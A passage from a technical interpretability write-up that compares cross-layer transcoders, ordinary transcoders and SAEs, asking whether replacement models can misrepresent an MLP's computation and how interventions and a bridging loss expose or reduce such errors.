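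The CLT had no matching features. Its graph traced the answer mostly to the first two layers, as though the model had memorised the phrase. Someone using that graph would have missed the general preference for verb forms to change. This is the best real-model evidence in the paper because it includes an intervention with a specific effect. But the CLT could lack these features because it is too small or poorly trained, as one commenter roughly argued. Lange and colleagues also concede that the CLT might be right about memorisation and the ordinary transcoders wrong.

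Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of the problem in the weights of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They calculated how much of each feature's squared decoder length goes to later layers. The more a feature writes to later layers, the less its encoder resembles any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They suggest that the cross-layer connections may be unfaithful, but describe the evidence as preliminary. The evidence is weak because there is also little reason to expect a feature that correctly combines the work of several layers to resemble one neuron.

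### Interventions can expose a wrong replacement

Researchers measure an intervention's effect in the original model, so a wrong transcoder can't guarantee the result it predicts. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this point about the swap from Texas to California in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Šekrst and Geld add that measuring effects in the original model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features being changed still belong to the transcoder.

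In the Boolean example, switching off the CLT's own feature gave the right answer, but doubling it gave an effect of the wrong size. Only removing $e$ exposed the missing step, and the third solution has no separate feature for $e$ that a researcher could have chosen. Experiments that confirm the arrows in a graph provide little evidence about missing arrows. To find those, a researcher needs candidates from another source, such as neurons or an ordinary transcoder. Lange and colleagues suggest looking for layers in which neurons clearly matter but the CLT has almost no active features.

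Predictions from a replacement can also hold in the original model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* traced a reasoning model's hesitation words, such as "wait", to about 5,600 features. Removing these features from the replacement shortened its answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, with only a slight loss of accuracy. The replacement correctly predicted the direction of the effect in a model whose behaviour the transcoders could not control.

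### When close activations aren't enough

In that study, it took an extra training term, the bridging loss, to make adapted layers work well alongside the reasoning model's own, even though the residual streams already matched closely. Each adapter is a transcoder that runs beside one of the base model's MLPs and supplies what reasoning training changed in it. Training compares the replacement's residual stream and final output with the reasoning model's. The bridging loss adds a test of whether the layers of the two models can work together:

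$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}} = \sum_\ell \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\; M_{\ge \ell}(\hat r^\ell)\big) + \sum_\ell \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\; \hat M_{\ge \ell}(r^\ell)\big).$$

Here $r^\ell$ and $\hat r^\ell$ are the streams entering layer $\ell$ in the reasoning model and the replacement. $M_{\ge \ell}$ and $\hat M_{\ge \ell}$ run the remaining layers of each, and $y$ is the reasoning model's output. The first sum runs the reasoning model's layers on the replacement's stream, and the second does the reverse. To save computation, each training step uses one randomly chosen layer instead of the full sums.

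With this loss, replacing only some of the reasoning model's layers always changed its output less than replacing all of them. Leaving out the loss did the most damage when the adapted layers came last and so took their input from the reasoning model's own layers. The adapted layers had probably come to depend on small peculiarities in the output of earlier adapted layers. A deviation of length 1 in a stream of length 100 adds only 0.0001 to the normalised squared error, but a later layer can be very sensitive to it.

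The experiment swapped whole layers rather than editing individual features, so it doesn't measure how wrong a predicted intervention would be. It does show that low error in the stream doesn't guarantee that two models will respond alike. The original training compared both the stream and the final output, and that was not enough to make the models respond alike.

### Do SAEs avoid the problem?

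An SAE can't misrepresent how an MLP works, because it doesn't describe the MLP's computation. This is an advantage, but it means researchers have to trace how one feature affects another through the MLP's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders to make that tracing unnecessary.

A researcher can also do without a transcoder and take derivatives through the original MLP. In Olah's example, these correctly predict that lowering the first coordinate of $p$ leaves the others unchanged, which the memorising transcoder gets wrong. But derivatives describe only small edits. If the first coordinate changes from 1 to −1, the correct output is still 1, but the derivative at $p$ predicts −1. A transcoder that had learned the original neurons would predict the correct output, because one feature would switch off and the other would switch on. For large edits, a faithful transcoder is therefore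 a better guide than the derivatives, though an unfaithful one may be worse.

SAEs can learn blunt features too. The outputs $y$ used to train an SAE would contain $p$ just as often, and a feature along $p$ would reduce the sparsity penalty by the same amount. Steering with that feature would move the same three coordinates together. Both the SAE's feature and the transcoder's would accurately describe a common output, but the transcoder's would also misrepresent how the model computes it.

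Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose dividing the work, with SAEs representing what the stream contains and a sparse set of linear transforms representing what the MLP does to it:

$$\hat m = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot h - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, h .$$

Each active transform applies a whole matrix, $U_t V_t$, to the input instead of writing one direction, so the Jacobian's rank can be much higher than the number of active transforms. In the 18-layer model, these transforms matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. But a transform has no fixed decoder direction to steer with, and its output depends on the rest of the input. The Jacobian comparison covers only infinitesimal changes, so it's unclear whether SAEs combined with these transforms would predict the effects of the much larger edits used in steering.
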